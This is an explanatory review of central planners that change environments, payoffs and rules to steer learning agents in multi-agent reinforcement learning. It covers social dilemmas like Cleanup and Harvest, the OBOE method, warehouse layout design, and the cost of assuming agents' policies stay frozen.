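# Central planners for learning agents: changing environments, payoffs and institutions to steer group behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning

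## Learning agents, social dilemmas and the central planner

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, share an environment, and each learns by trial and error to collect as much reward for itself as it can. These agents often settle into behaviour that is bad for all of them, such as stripping a common field of apples or all crowding onto the same road. A central planner is an additional agent outside the group that changes the group's environment, payoffs or rules to serve a designer's goal. That goal is most often social welfare, the sum of all the agents' rewards. The agents still choose their own actions, so the outcome depends on what they learn in response to the planner's changes.

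Road tolls are the familiar human case. Suppose commuters have two roads to work. One always takes an hour. The other takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the commuters use it. The second road is never slower, so everybody takes it and everybody spends an hour. If half of them used each road, the average would be three quarters of an hour. A toll on the second road, worth half an hour of a commuter's time, produces exactly that split, because both roads then cost the equivalent of one hour. (No commuter is better off until the toll money comes back in some form, a detail that returns with every planner that pays or taxes.)

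### Agents that learn in a shared world

The standard model is the Markov game. At each step the world is in some state *s*. Every agent sees all or part of that state and picks an action. The state and the joint action together fix the probabilities of the next state and a reward rᵢ for each agent *i*. Over one run of play, an episode, agent *i* collects the return

Rᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With a single agent the model shrinks to a Markov decision process, the setting of ordinary reinforcement learning.

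A policy πᵢ(a | o) gives the probability that agent *i* takes action *a* after observing *o*. In the larger experiments the policy is a neural network, and learning consists of changing the network's parameters, θᵢ. Policy-gradient learning changes them in small uphill steps. The agent plays, estimates how its expected return J would respond to a slight change in each parameter, and moves the parameters in the direction that raises J. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, give the slope as

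∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a) ],

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*, and E is an average over play. Put crudely, actions that lead to high returns become more probable.

An agent in a group can treat the others as part of its environment and run a single-agent algorithm. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, explains when this works. An independent learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process exactly when the other agents' policies stay fixed, which they don't if those agents are learning too.

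If the learning settles at all, a natural resting place is a Nash equilibrium: a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Write Vᵢ for agent *i*'s expected return and π₋ᵢ for everyone else's policies. The condition, which Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, state for Markov games, is

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent *i* and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

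This is a condition about stability only. An equilibrium can be terrible for everyone in it.

### Social dilemmas in two-by-two form

A matrix game is a Markov game with two agents, one state and one step. Each agent either cooperates or defects. An agent receives R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, T (temptation) when it defects against a cooperator, and S (sucker) when it cooperates against a defector. Baumann and colleagues count such a game as a social dilemma if R exceeds P, S and the average of T and S, but the agents still have some reason to defect. That reason may be greed (T − R), the gain from exploiting a cooperator, or fear (P − S), the loss an agent avoids by defecting when the other agent defects. Their experiments fix R at 3 and P at 1 and vary T and S.

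| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities with which the two agents cooperate. Weighting the four outcomes by their probabilities gives agent 1 an expected payoff of

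V₁ = 3p₁p₂ + 0·p₁(1 − p₂) + 4(1 − p₁)p₂ + 1·(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁ + 3p₂.

By symmetry V₂ = 1 − p₂ + 3p₁, and total welfare is

V₁ + V₂ = 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂.

So cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. Welfare rises from 2 under mutual defection to 6 under mutual cooperation, but the slope of V₁ in p₁ is −1 whatever agent 2 does. Two policy-gradient learners therefore move towards defection from any starting point, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

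In the Stag Hunt, V₁ = 1 − p₁ + p₂ + 2p₁p₂, whose slope in p₁ is 2p₂ − 1. An agent therefore does better by cooperating if the other agent cooperates more than half the time, and by defecting if it cooperates less. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the learners' starting point decides which one they reach. A planner has to change which action earns more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a temporary intervention might be enough in the Stag Hunt, because neither agent gains by defecting once both cooperate.

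### Four larger test games

In games that run for many steps, no single action amounts to "cooperate". *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines cooperation and defection as two sets of policies, and compares the average payoff of each set as the number of cooperators varies. A game is a social dilemma if mutual cooperation gives a higher average payoff than either mutual defection or cooperating among defectors, and if greed, fear or both are present.

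Two of their grid-world games have become standard tests. In both, five agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, an aquifer waters the apple field and steadily fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and beyond a threshold they stop growing. Each episode begins just past that threshold, so no apples grow until an agent cleans. Cleaning earns nothing, and the cleaner is away from the apples while others pick them. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples surround them, and a patch that is stripped bare never recovers, so agents need to limit their picking. Hughes and colleagues checked that both games are real dilemmas by training agents in modified versions and comparing payoffs. They removed some agents' ability to clean in Cleanup, and stopped some agents in Harvest from picking where apples were scarce.

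Escape Room is much smaller but surprisingly hard. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) place N agents in a room with a door and a lever. An agent that leaves by the door receives a reward of 10, but the door opens only while M other agents pull the lever, and each of them receives a penalty of 1 for pulling. Any agent that moves while too few agents are pulling also receives a penalty of 1. The best possible total is 10(N − M) − M, which is 9 with two agents and one at the lever, and 8 with three agents and two at the lever. Independent policy-gradient learners do not reach this total. They stay where they are or go to the closed door, and the group's return ends up negative. An extra reward of slightly more than 1 for pulling the lever would remove the disincentive to pull it.

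Gather-Trade-Build is a toy economy from *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott et al., 2021). Four agents on a 25-by-25 grid, or ten on a larger one, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins in an auction, and use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed building skill. Every action takes labour. An agent's utility rises with its coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with its labour. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. The planner sets the marginal tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each year, and the revenue goes back to all agents in equal shares at the end. The planner observes prices and inventories but not the agents' skills.

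Without being told to specialise, agents with high building skill learn to buy materials and build, while the others learn to gather materials and sell them. Higher taxes make incomes more equal but reduce production. One of the two objectives that Zheng and colleagues give the planner is therefore equality times productivity, where equality is 1 if all agents hold the same number of coins and 0 if one agent holds everything. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, note that nobody has shown this game to be a social dilemma. Success in it means a better trade-off between equality and productivity, which is somewhat different from getting agents out of a social dilemma like Escape Room.

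### What the planner can change

Any change that the planner makes is an intervention, and the Markov game has three places where one can land.

The planner can edit the state or layout of the world. For example, it might move waste out of the aquifer in Cleanup or build a wall in Harvest. The payoffs for each action stay the same, but the agents face a different state. The layout also includes the connections between agents. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes earlier work in which a learning system raised cooperation by recommending changes to social connections.

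The planner can also change payoffs by adding an incentive, positive or negative, to an agent's reward. Baumann and colleagues point out that if incentives were unlimited, the planner could add to each agent's reward the sum of everyone else's, so that all agents would maximise the same total. This would require large incentives and may not work outside small games. Hughes and colleagues warn that naively optimising group reward produces lazy agents, which receive the group's reward whatever they do and so learn to do little. The interesting versions of the problem therefore restrict the planner. Baumann and colleagues cap each incentive, penalise the planner for using it, and in some experiments only let the planner move reward from one agent to another.

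The planner's remaining option is to change the rules, which determine what actions are available, who moves when, and how bids become prices or votes become decisions. In the formal model, these are changes to the action sets or to the way one state leads to the next. The distinction between rules and payoffs is not sharp. A tax schedule is a rule, but it affects agents in Gather-Trade-Build only through the coins they keep.

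### The two-level problem

Let η stand for the planner's choice, whichever lever it pulls. In simplified notation, the problem that Yang and colleagues set out in 2022 is

maximise over η: J_planner(η, θ̂) − cost(η),

subject to: for every agent *i*, θ̂ᵢ maximises Jᵢ(θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ; η) over θᵢ.

The lower line describes a Nash equilibrium of the game that η creates. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the planner needs the solution to the lower line before it can evaluate the upper one, and each change to η means the lower problem must be solved again.

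The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why it is hard for a planner to find the right incentive. Suppose the planner pays a bonus *c* to any agent that cooperates, and agents 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Agent 1's payoff is then 1 − p₁ + 3p₂ + cp₁, which has slope c − 1 in p₁. Both agents therefore learn to defect if the bonus is below 1, giving a welfare before payments of 2, and to cooperate if it is above 1, giving 6. A bonus just above 1 costs the planner a little over 2 per round. But a planner that tries c = 0.3 and then c = 0.6 gets the same bad outcome both times, so it can't tell whether to raise or lower the bonus.

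The lower line may also have more than one solution. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) studies a leader that makes side payments to followers. Even when followers do not affect one another, as in this paper, a follower can be indifferent between policies that differ in value to the leader. An optimistic formulation assumes that followers break such ties in the leader's favour, and a pessimistic one assumes the opposite. The paper uses the optimistic formulation, which is a generous assumption when followers are self-interested. The two equilibria of the Stag Hunt differ in a similar way. With no intervention, the game's value is 6 under the optimistic formulation and 2 under the pessimistic one.

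Centralised training, a common technique for teams of cooperating agents, avoids these difficulties by removing the lower line. One controller adjusts every agent's parameters to maximise a single team reward, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it sets p₁ and p₂ to 1. The planner cannot adjust the agents' parameters directly, so it has to change what they learn from and wait for them to learn. In 2020, Yang and colleagues ruled out central control because, they argued, it scales poorly to large populations and self-interested parties may refuse to adopt it. Their experiments still use a centrally trained controller as a benchmark, because its score approximates the best that any incentive scheme could reach.

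### Mechanism design

Economists have long studied how to write rules under which selfish behaviour produces a good result. Baumann and colleagues trace this field, mechanism design, to William Vickrey's work of 1961. It covers the arrangements that control "how prices are agreed, taxes are set, and electoral votes are tallied" (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, *Deep mechanism design*, 2025).

The classical theory concentrates on private information. A seller, for example, does not know what the bidders would pay, and a good auction makes honest bidding their best strategy. Mguni and colleagues note the well-known result that if agents may have arbitrary reward functions, no mechanism can both guarantee honesty and produce whatever behaviour the designer wants. Theorists therefore usually consider only reward functions in which money is a simple added term. Work on planners for learning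 agents mostly leaves out the question of honesty and keeps the complicated rewards. Yang and colleagues (2022) defend this omission by arguing that their agents have no fixed private preferences to report, since the incentive itself is part of what each agent wants. As a result of keeping the complicated rewards, researchers have to simulate learning to find out how agents behave, and they can rarely prove results.

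In economics, the Lucas critique holds that past data do not capture how people will respond to a new policy. Zheng and colleagues cite it as a reason to simulate agents that learn.

### Ways of treating adaptation

The Lucas critique concerns how agents respond to an intervention. Learning agents respond by adapting, which means they change their policies as they learn under it. Methods for building planners differ most in how they handle this adaptation, and the cooperation bonus *c* makes the differences easy to see.

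The least demanding approach is to assume frozen policies, meaning that the agents keep behaving as before. Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2020) use recorded play this way in *Should I tear down this wall?* to predict the effect of changing a layout. If two agents have settled on defecting, any bonus for cooperating looks worthless under this assumption, because the agents never change their behaviour to collect it.

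The planner can also let the agents relearn under each candidate design and compare the results, as Mguni and colleagues do. This would locate the threshold at c = 1, but it requires a new round of training for every value the planner tries. Zheng and colleagues avoid these repeated rounds by training the planner and the agents at the same time. The agents must then learn while the design keeps changing, and the planner judges its choices by agents that have not yet adapted to them.

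A planner can also differentiate through the agents' learning, as in the 2022 method of Yang and colleagues. It calculates how a small change in the incentive would alter the agents' next update, which gives it information even when the change doesn't affect the final outcome. For example, when the bonus rises from 0.3 to 0.6, both agents still end up defecting, but the slope that pulls them toward defection weakens from −0.7 to −0.4, and the planner can detect this improvement from the derivative.

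The last approach proves results about a whole class of learners instead of simulating particular ones. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) assume only that each agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average reward approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. They then derive bounds on how much a planner must pay to bring such agents to a chosen equilibrium.

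## Choosing changes to the environment from recorded behaviour

Optimize By Observational Extrapolation (OBOE), a method from Kramár and colleagues, uses recorded behaviour to predict the effects of changing an environment, without trying any intervention in reality or in simulation. They give the example of a town council considering a roundabout at an intersection with long waits and poor visibility. The council could build the roundabout and measure the traffic, but at great expense. A traffic simulator costs less, but somebody has to write it, and it may leave out bad weather or electric scooters. With OBOE, the council would record ordinary traffic in many places, train a model on the recordings, and use the model to predict the effects of altering the intersection. The method assumes that the agents' policies stay fixed.

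### From recordings to a decision

OBOE starts with a large set of episodes in which no planner intervenes. A neural network learns from them to predict the reward Fᵢ(s) that agent *i* will collect from state *s* during the rest of the episode. Training uses supervised learning to minimise the squared difference between Fᵢ(s) and the reward the agent then collected.

When the time comes to intervene, the planner takes a snapshot of the current state and makes an edited copy for each candidate intervention *a*. One copy might have an extra wall and another might have a wall missing. The network predicts every agent's future reward from each edited copy, s′ₐ. The planner adds the reward Cᵢ that agent *i* has already collected, and combines the totals for all *k* agents into a group metric M:

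Q̂(s, a) = M( C₁ + F₁(s′ₐ), …, C_k + F_k(s′ₐ) ).

The planner then carries out the intervention with the best Q̂, the intervention's estimated value to the planner. Evaluating each candidate takes only one pass through the network.

M can be any function of the agents' returns. Kramár and colleagues use the total return and the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents receive the same amount and approaches 1 in a large group when one agent receives everything. Computing the Gini index from predicted average returns can give the wrong answer even when every prediction is right. For example, suppose two agents fight over a patch of 100 apples, the winner takes them all, and each agent wins half the time. A perfect network predicts 50 apples for each agent, so the Gini index of its predictions is 0, but the Gini index of every actual episode is 0.5. Kramár and colleagues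 acknowledge this bias and disregard it.

### Twenty tasks, of which eleven were informative

The experiments use versions of Cleanup and Harvest with episodes of 1,000 steps. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning cope with neither dilemma, so Kramár and colleagues changed the training. In Cleanup, they trained a "prosocial" policy that received an extra reward for each unit of waste it cleaned and an "antisocial" policy that was penalised for cleaning, and they mixed the two in different proportions. In Harvest, attempts to pick an apple sometimes failed during training if few other apples were nearby. The resulting Cleanup groups collect close to the maximum number of apples. The planner therefore adjusts groups that already function fairly well, which is easier than moving a group out of mutual defection.

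The planner acts once per episode. In Cleanup, it acts at step 325, around when the waste and apples have had time to build up. It can move one of the five agents to one of seven fixed places, shift all the waste in a given direction within the aquifer, or shift the apples within the field. In Harvest, it acts at step 30 and chooses among 15 randomly generated walls to add, or 15 stretches of existing wall to remove. It can always choose to do nothing. There are 20 tasks, one for each combination of five kinds of intervention, two metrics, and the aim of raising or lowering the metric.

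Some of these tasks are poor tests of a planner's skill, because either no intervention would matter or one fixed intervention works best in every state. To identify them, Kramár and colleagues built a benchmark planner with access to the real simulator. For each candidate intervention, they ran the rest of the episode five times with different random seeds. The benchmark chose an intervention using the average of four runs and was scored on the fifth, because scoring a choice on the same runs that led to it would reward lucky runs. A task passed the filter only if the benchmark beat both a random choice and the best fixed intervention by a statistically significant margin.

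Eleven tasks passed. Four were eliminated because moving apples had no detectable effect on anything. The two Cleanup tasks that called for a higher total return also failed with the remaining changes. Shifting the waste in one particular direction, whatever the state, raised the return by 29.1, compared with 23.6 for the benchmark, so a planner that can make this change needs only a simple rule and not a predictive model.

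### What the planner achieved

Kramár and colleagues trained three types of network on about 200,000 episodes per game. One was a multi-layer perceptron, which receives the state as a long list of numbers. Another was a convolutional network, which receives it as an image-like grid. The third was a relational network, which represents agents and map locations as nodes in a graph and computes how they affect one another. To compare tasks with different units, they scored each planner by its effectiveness:

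effectiveness = (M_planner − M_random) / (M_benchmark − M_random),

where each M is the average metric that the planner in question achieved. A score of 0 means the planner did no better than a random choice, and 100% means it matched the benchmark.

OBOE scored 56% on average across the networks and the eleven tasks, but the scores varied widely. The table gives the published effects for the relational network, relative to no intervention, and the effectiveness calculated from them using the formula.

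| Intervention | Goal | Random choice | Simulator benchmark | OBOE, relational network | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an agent (Cleanup) | Lower total return | −4.5 | −71.8 | −96.7 | 137% |
| Move an agent (Cleanup) | Lower Gini index | +0.0026 | −0.0039 | −0.0034 | 92% |
| Move an agent (Cleanup) | Raise Gini index | +0.0026 | +0.0481 | +0.0464 | 96% |
| Move waste (Cleanup) | Lower total return | +6.8 | −14.1 | −7.8 | 70% |
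| Add a wall (Harvest) | Lower total return | −1.5 | −99.1 | −26.0 | 25% |
| Add a wall (Harvest) | Raise total return | −1.5 | +71.2 | +13.4 | 20% |
| Add a wall (Harvest) | Lower Gini index | +0.0152 | −0.0219 | +0.0028 | 33% |
| Add a wall (Harvest) | Raise Gini index | +0.0152 | +0.0993 | +0.0433 | 33% |
| Remove a wall (Harvest) | Raise total return | +12.9 | +37.8 | +44.4 | 127% |
| Remove a wall (Harvest) | Lower Gini index | −0.0007 | −0.0093 | −0.0054 | 55% |
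| Remove a wall (Harvest) | Raise Gini index | −0.0007 | +0.0092 | +0.0041 | 48% |

The planner was most successful when removing walls to raise total return. It gained 44.4 on a baseline of about 585, more than the benchmark gained with the real simulator. Its clearest failure was adding walls for the same purpose, which gained 13.4 compared with the benchmark's 71.2. When it added a wall to reduce inequality, its choices made inequality slightly worse than leaving the map unchanged.

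The relational network was the only one that beat a random choice on all eleven tasks. Each of the others did worse than random on two. The convolutional network made the most accurate predictions on recorded episodes in both games, but it gained nothing in Harvest when its goal was to raise total return by adding walls. Low error on recorded play evidently doesn't guarantee good choices among edited states, which is a problem for anyone who has only recordings to judge a model by. Kramár and colleagues caution against ranking the network types from only two games.

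The method can also be used to pursue harmful goals. Six of the eleven tasks called for lower total return or higher inequality, and the planner often did well on them. In Cleanup, the relational network's choice of which agent to move, and where, raised the Gini index by 0.046 from a baseline of 0.197, while even the benchmark could lower it by only 0.004. When adding walls in Harvest, the benchmark raised the index by 0.099 when the goal was more inequality and lowered it by 0.022 when the goal was less. In both cases, the available edits could raise inequality far more than they could lower it.

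### Why correlations can be enough

Recorded behaviour is usually poor evidence about the effects of interventions. People who carry umbrellas get rained on more often than people who don't, but handing out umbrellas does not cause rain. Dark clouds lead people to carry umbrellas and also bring rain, and a model trained without data on the clouds will wrongly predict that handing out umbrellas makes rain more likely.

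OBOE escapes this problem to the extent that its state description includes the clouds. In a Markov environment, the present state contains everything that bears on the future, so it makes no difference how the state came about. If the planner creates state s′ by an edit, what follows has the same average as if play had reached s′ unaided:

E[ Rᵢ | planner sets the state to s′ ] = E[ Rᵢ | play reaches s′ by itself ].

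The left side is a causal effect, and the right side is an average over recordings, which the network learns to predict. Kramár and colleagues base their argument on this equality. The argument requires a complete state description and a network that is accurate at s′.

In Cleanup, an incomplete description of the state could mislead the planner. Prosocial agents presumably spend more time near the aquifer than antisocial ones. A network without information about which agents are prosocial might therefore learn to associate any agent near the aquifer with clean water and plentiful apples. The planner would then move an antisocial agent there, and the agent would not clean the water. Kramár and colleagues prevented this by including each agent's type in the input. However, the recorded state does not include the memory in the agents' recurrent networks, and after an edit that memory still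 reflects the world before it. The games are therefore only approximately Markov.

The equality also depends on the agents' policies staying fixed, because the agents must respond to s′ as they did in the recordings. Kramár and colleagues state this as a limitation.

Most of the trouble in Harvest seems to come from inaccurate predictions at s′. The relational network's average effectiveness is about 99% over the four Cleanup tasks, 77% for removing walls in Harvest and 28% for adding them. This order roughly follows how strange the edited states are. In Cleanup, an agent or a patch of waste in an unusual place still resembles something that happens in normal play. The generator that produced the Harvest maps sometimes left holes in walls and sometimes left rooms without walls, so the recordings included fairly open layouts. They contained no free-standing walls, so the network can predict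 how agents behave around one only from its general tendencies.

The planner's selection rule can make such errors worse because it picks the candidate with the highest predicted value, which is often one whose value the network overestimates. With 16 options the damage is limited, but a planner that searched thousands of layouts would have many more chances to pick an overestimated one.

A learned model can beat the real simulator because the simulator's results are noisy. The agents choose their actions partly at random, and a few chance events can change how a whole episode turns out. In Harvest, the best network's squared error of 1,205 means its predictions typically miss by about 35 points per agent, against an average return of about 117. The benchmark averages only four runs per candidate, which halves the noise, and then picks the best of 16 averages. The network is trained on 200,000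 episodes, so its predictions may be biased, but they are much less affected by chance. A benchmark with hundreds of runs per candidate would presumably beat the network everywhere, so the scores above 100% reflect the limited number of simulations as well as a good model. Kramár and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using the network to shortlist candidates and a computationally demanding simulator to check them.

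### Layouts for agents that respond

Walls can have quite different effects once agents adapt to them. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained groups of 12 agents from scratch on several maps of a game much like Harvest. Agents can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. Three of the maps had identical apples and differed only in their walls. On one map each region had a single entrance, on another each had several, and on the third the regions had no walls.

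Inequality rose on the single-entrance map because one agent learned to guard an entrance before the others did, and it kept most of the apples behind it for a long time before the rest caught up. On another map, where one of the single-entrance regions was also more fertile, the others never caught up. Agents on the more open maps gained no such advantage from learning early. The walls thus affected equality mainly through a skill that agents learned because of the walls, and recordings of agents trained on open maps would contain little or no trace of that skill.

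No planner chose those maps, but separate work does optimise layouts for moving agents, usually robots in a warehouse. Earlier methods often judged a shelf arrangement by the average distance between shelves and workstations. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (2023) points out that this ignores congestion, so it optimises throughput instead, and it also considers irregular shelf arrangements. It draws on quality-diversity search, which divides the possible designs into cells according to features the user picks and looks for the best design in each cell, producing a varied collection of good layouts instead of just one.

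In *Co-Optimization of Environment and Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Navigation* (Gao, Yang and Prorok, 2024), the robots learn as well. Training alternates between two steps. One uses reinforcement learning to improve the network that steers the robots through the current layouts. The other updates the network that places the obstacles, to improve the robots' performance under their current policy. In simulated warehouses, four robots travelled faster and collided less in the resulting layouts than in hand-designed or random ones. The layouts' asymmetry also encouraged robots with mirror-image routes to take different paths.

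A simpler test showed that an obstacle can help even in an otherwise empty space. Robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side, so their shortest paths all met in the middle. A round obstacle at the centre blocked these paths, but it also led the robots to circulate in one direction. With a well-chosen radius, the robots collided much less than in the empty space, and the best radius grew as the number of robots rose from 8 to 16. An obstacle that was too large made the routes inefficient. Gao, Yang and Prorok describe this as a trade-off between hindrance and guidance.

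A more recent method calculates which way to push each obstacle. Gao, Fadini and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Environment-Trajectory Co-Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Navigation*, have an optimiser plan the robots' trajectories for a given layout ϑ. The best trajectories x* satisfy a set of equations, which can be summarised as g(x*, ϑ) = 0. If the obstacles move slightly, x* must shift so that the equations still hold, and the implicit function theorem gives the size of that shift:

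dx*/dϑ = −(∂g/∂x)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂ϑ.

Gradient ascent can then adjust the layout to increase a measure of safety that accounts for how the robots' routes change. This is much more efficient than trying layouts one by one. However, the method requires trajectories that come from solving a known optimisation problem, which is rarely available for agents that learn by trial and error.

The robots in both navigation studies also share a goal. In the 2024 study, a single objective covers the layout and the robots' policy, and in the 2026 study, one optimiser plans all the trajectories together. Neither study involves the central difficulty of a social dilemma, where each agent may have reason to exploit a layout that is better for the group.

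*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) does use self-interested learners, to study new links in transport networks. Two groups of 100 commuters start from different places and learn by trial and error which route has the lowest travel cost. The first network is a version of Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes traffic worse. With fully rational commuters, a new free link raises the total travel cost from 300 to 400, because everybody takes it. With learning commuters, the total ended up between those figures. When one group learned faster, it had shorter journeys, but the total cost was about the same as with equal learning rates.

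The other network is a simplified Amsterdam metro. At equilibrium, adding the North–South line lowers the total cost from 9,700 to 7,349, and then adding a hypothetical link between the west of the city and Amstel station lowers it to 6,648. Each addition also narrows the gap between the two groups. In the simulations, commuters with equal learning rates eventually reached the efficient outcome. With unequal rates, some runs on the fully extended network settled at a higher cost than necessary, and the slower-learning group sometimes had a lasting disadvantage. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that planners phase in new routes or give slower-learning groups better travel information. They fixed the extensions in advance, so they evaluated layouts for learning agents but did not search for a good one.

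A planner can also learn from its own past interventions. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict the next state from the current state, the planner's chosen intervention and an estimate of each agent's hidden traits, such as its skills or preferences. The planner acts in the real environment, the model learns from the results, and the planner then practises on the model before acting again. The model has to infer the agents' traits from their behaviour, whereas OBOE's network received the agents' types as input. Because the model's data include interventions, it has less need to extrapolate, though the planner's clumsy early interventions can do harm in the real environment.

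In one test, the planner places five facilities on a small grid so that eight agents with different tastes visit them as often as possible. In another, it regroups four agents into teams every ten steps without being told what each can produce. In both, the method needed fewer real training steps than standard reinforcement learning to reach the same reward, and its final reward was higher. But the agents in the facility test follow fixed rules, and the theory behind the model assumes that an agent's policy stays fixed given its traits and the intervention. Agents keep learning only in a third test, where the planner sets taxes in Gather-Trade-Build. The planner achieved about the same productivity as the standard method in that test, with more equality.

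*OpenSocialJax* (2026) also varies the layouts and rules of Cleanup and Harvest. To test how well agents adapt, it randomly generates a new map for each episode, along with hidden rules that agents have to work out through play, such as which tools remove which kinds of waste. The generator could supply the varied recordings that OBOE lacked in Harvest, or a harder test for a planner that edits layouts.

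### Intervening on a single agent

Moving one agent in Cleanup was among OBOE's most effective changes. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explores how much a planner could achieve by influencing only one agent in a team that shares a task. Such teams often have several equilibria that are equally good for the task, and the designer may prefer one of them, for instance because it follows a human convention. Guiding every agent towards it may be impractical, as with all the cars at a busy junction, but guiding one car could be enough if the others adjust to it.

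The theory uses influence diagrams, graphs that show which decisions affect which payoffs. Such a diagram shows whether agent A needs to know agent B's policy to choose its own. If each agent's choice depends on the other's, agents that learn separately keep adjusting to each other and may never settle on matching behaviour. An outside signal that guides A can remove this circular dependence, because B can then respond to something predictable and learning can proceed in order.

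The chosen agent receives an additional reward for the designer's secondary goal, and a small network turns the agent's observations and the goal into extra input for its learning algorithm. The other agents receive only the task reward. The intervention leaves the environment and the other agents' payoffs unchanged, but it is still partly an incentive for the chosen agent.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a navigation game and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players have limited information and rely heavily on conventions. When agents learned separately and one of them was guided, they did about as well at the main task as centrally trained teams, and sometimes better. Guiding every agent in the same way gave similar task scores but often failed to produce the behaviour the designer wanted. When the researchers kept the additional reward but removed the extra network, the guided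 agent still pursued the secondary goal, but the team did worse at the main task.

These results come from settings that suit the method. The agents share a task reward, the secondary goal must not conflict with it, and the designer has to know in advance which agents influence which others. Selfish agents are harder to steer this way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, paying one agent to cooperate does not change the other's incentive to defect, so the other defects and collects the temptation payoff.

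## Why adaptation is left out, and what that costs

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that OBOE "does not address how learning agents might change their policies" in response to the planner. Their experiments could not show how much this matters, because they measured the effect of a new wall or a relocated agent by running the rest of the episode with the same trained policies as before. The simulator benchmark used those policies too. OBOE's average effectiveness of 56% therefore applies only to agents whose policies stay fixed, and even a planner that scored 100% on this test could choose changes that backfire once the agents adapt.

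An agent with a frozen policy still reacts to what it observes, so it walks around a new wall. But it can't learn a new rule, such as guarding the only entrance the wall leaves open, and it can't learn to expect the planner's interventions. If a planner opened up walled rooms at step 30 of every episode, agents that kept learning might stop claiming rooms early, and replaying the old policies would not show that change.

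### When frozen policies are a reasonable assumption

OBOE's recordings were made without a planner, so they don't show how agents respond to one. This is a good reason to leave adaptation out when nobody has tried anything like the intervention. The reason is weaker when the recordings come from groups that have each adapted to different surroundings. Drivers in towns with roundabouts have had years to get used to them, so comparing towns could capture some of the long-run effect, provided the towns don't differ in other ways that matter. OBOE's recordings lack this variation because they all came from the same few trained policies.

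Another reason to leave out adaptation is the computation it requires. In Cleanup the planner has 36 options when it moves an agent, including doing nothing, and training a new group of agents for each would take far more computation than one pass through a network. That makes retraining impractical for choosing an intervention, but it could still be used to check the choice. Kramár and colleagues could have switched on the finished planner and let the agents go on training with it in place, which would take one training run per task. Outside a simulator, limits on retraining are harder to avoid. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

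A planner may also not know how the agents learn. That is a serious obstacle when the agents are people or another company's software, but Kramár and colleagues trained their own agents, so they knew how the agents learned. A planner can also observe the result of learning without knowing the learning rule. For example, a council can count the cars on a road a year after a policy change without having an equation for how commuters change their habits.

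If the planner and the agents learn at the same time, each one's data go out of date as the other changes. This is a good reason to change the planner's rule slowly, or to hold it fixed while the agents settle, but not to treat the agents as if they never learn.

Assuming frozen policies is most reasonable when the planner intervenes once, late in the agents' time together, because they then have little time to learn from the intervention and no later chance to use what they learn. OBOE's planner acts once per episode, but early enough that most of the episode remains. More importantly, agents in these games learn over many episodes. The assumption is fair for a planner that acts in only one episode. If the planner acts in every episode, agents can learn to respond to it, just as drivers can adapt to a roundabout that stays in place for decades.

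### A bonus that looks worthless

The harm from assuming frozen policies is easiest to calculate in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. Suppose the agents' current probabilities of cooperating, p₁ and p₂, are both 0.25, and the planner is considering a bonus *c* for cooperating. Welfare before payments is 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂ = 3. This formula does not include the bonus, so such a planner predicts a welfare of 3 for every bonus. If it also subtracts the payments, it predicts 3 − 0.5c and chooses no bonus.

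| Bonus *c* | Welfare, frozen policies | After payments | Welfare, after relearning | After payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.75 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 2.45 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

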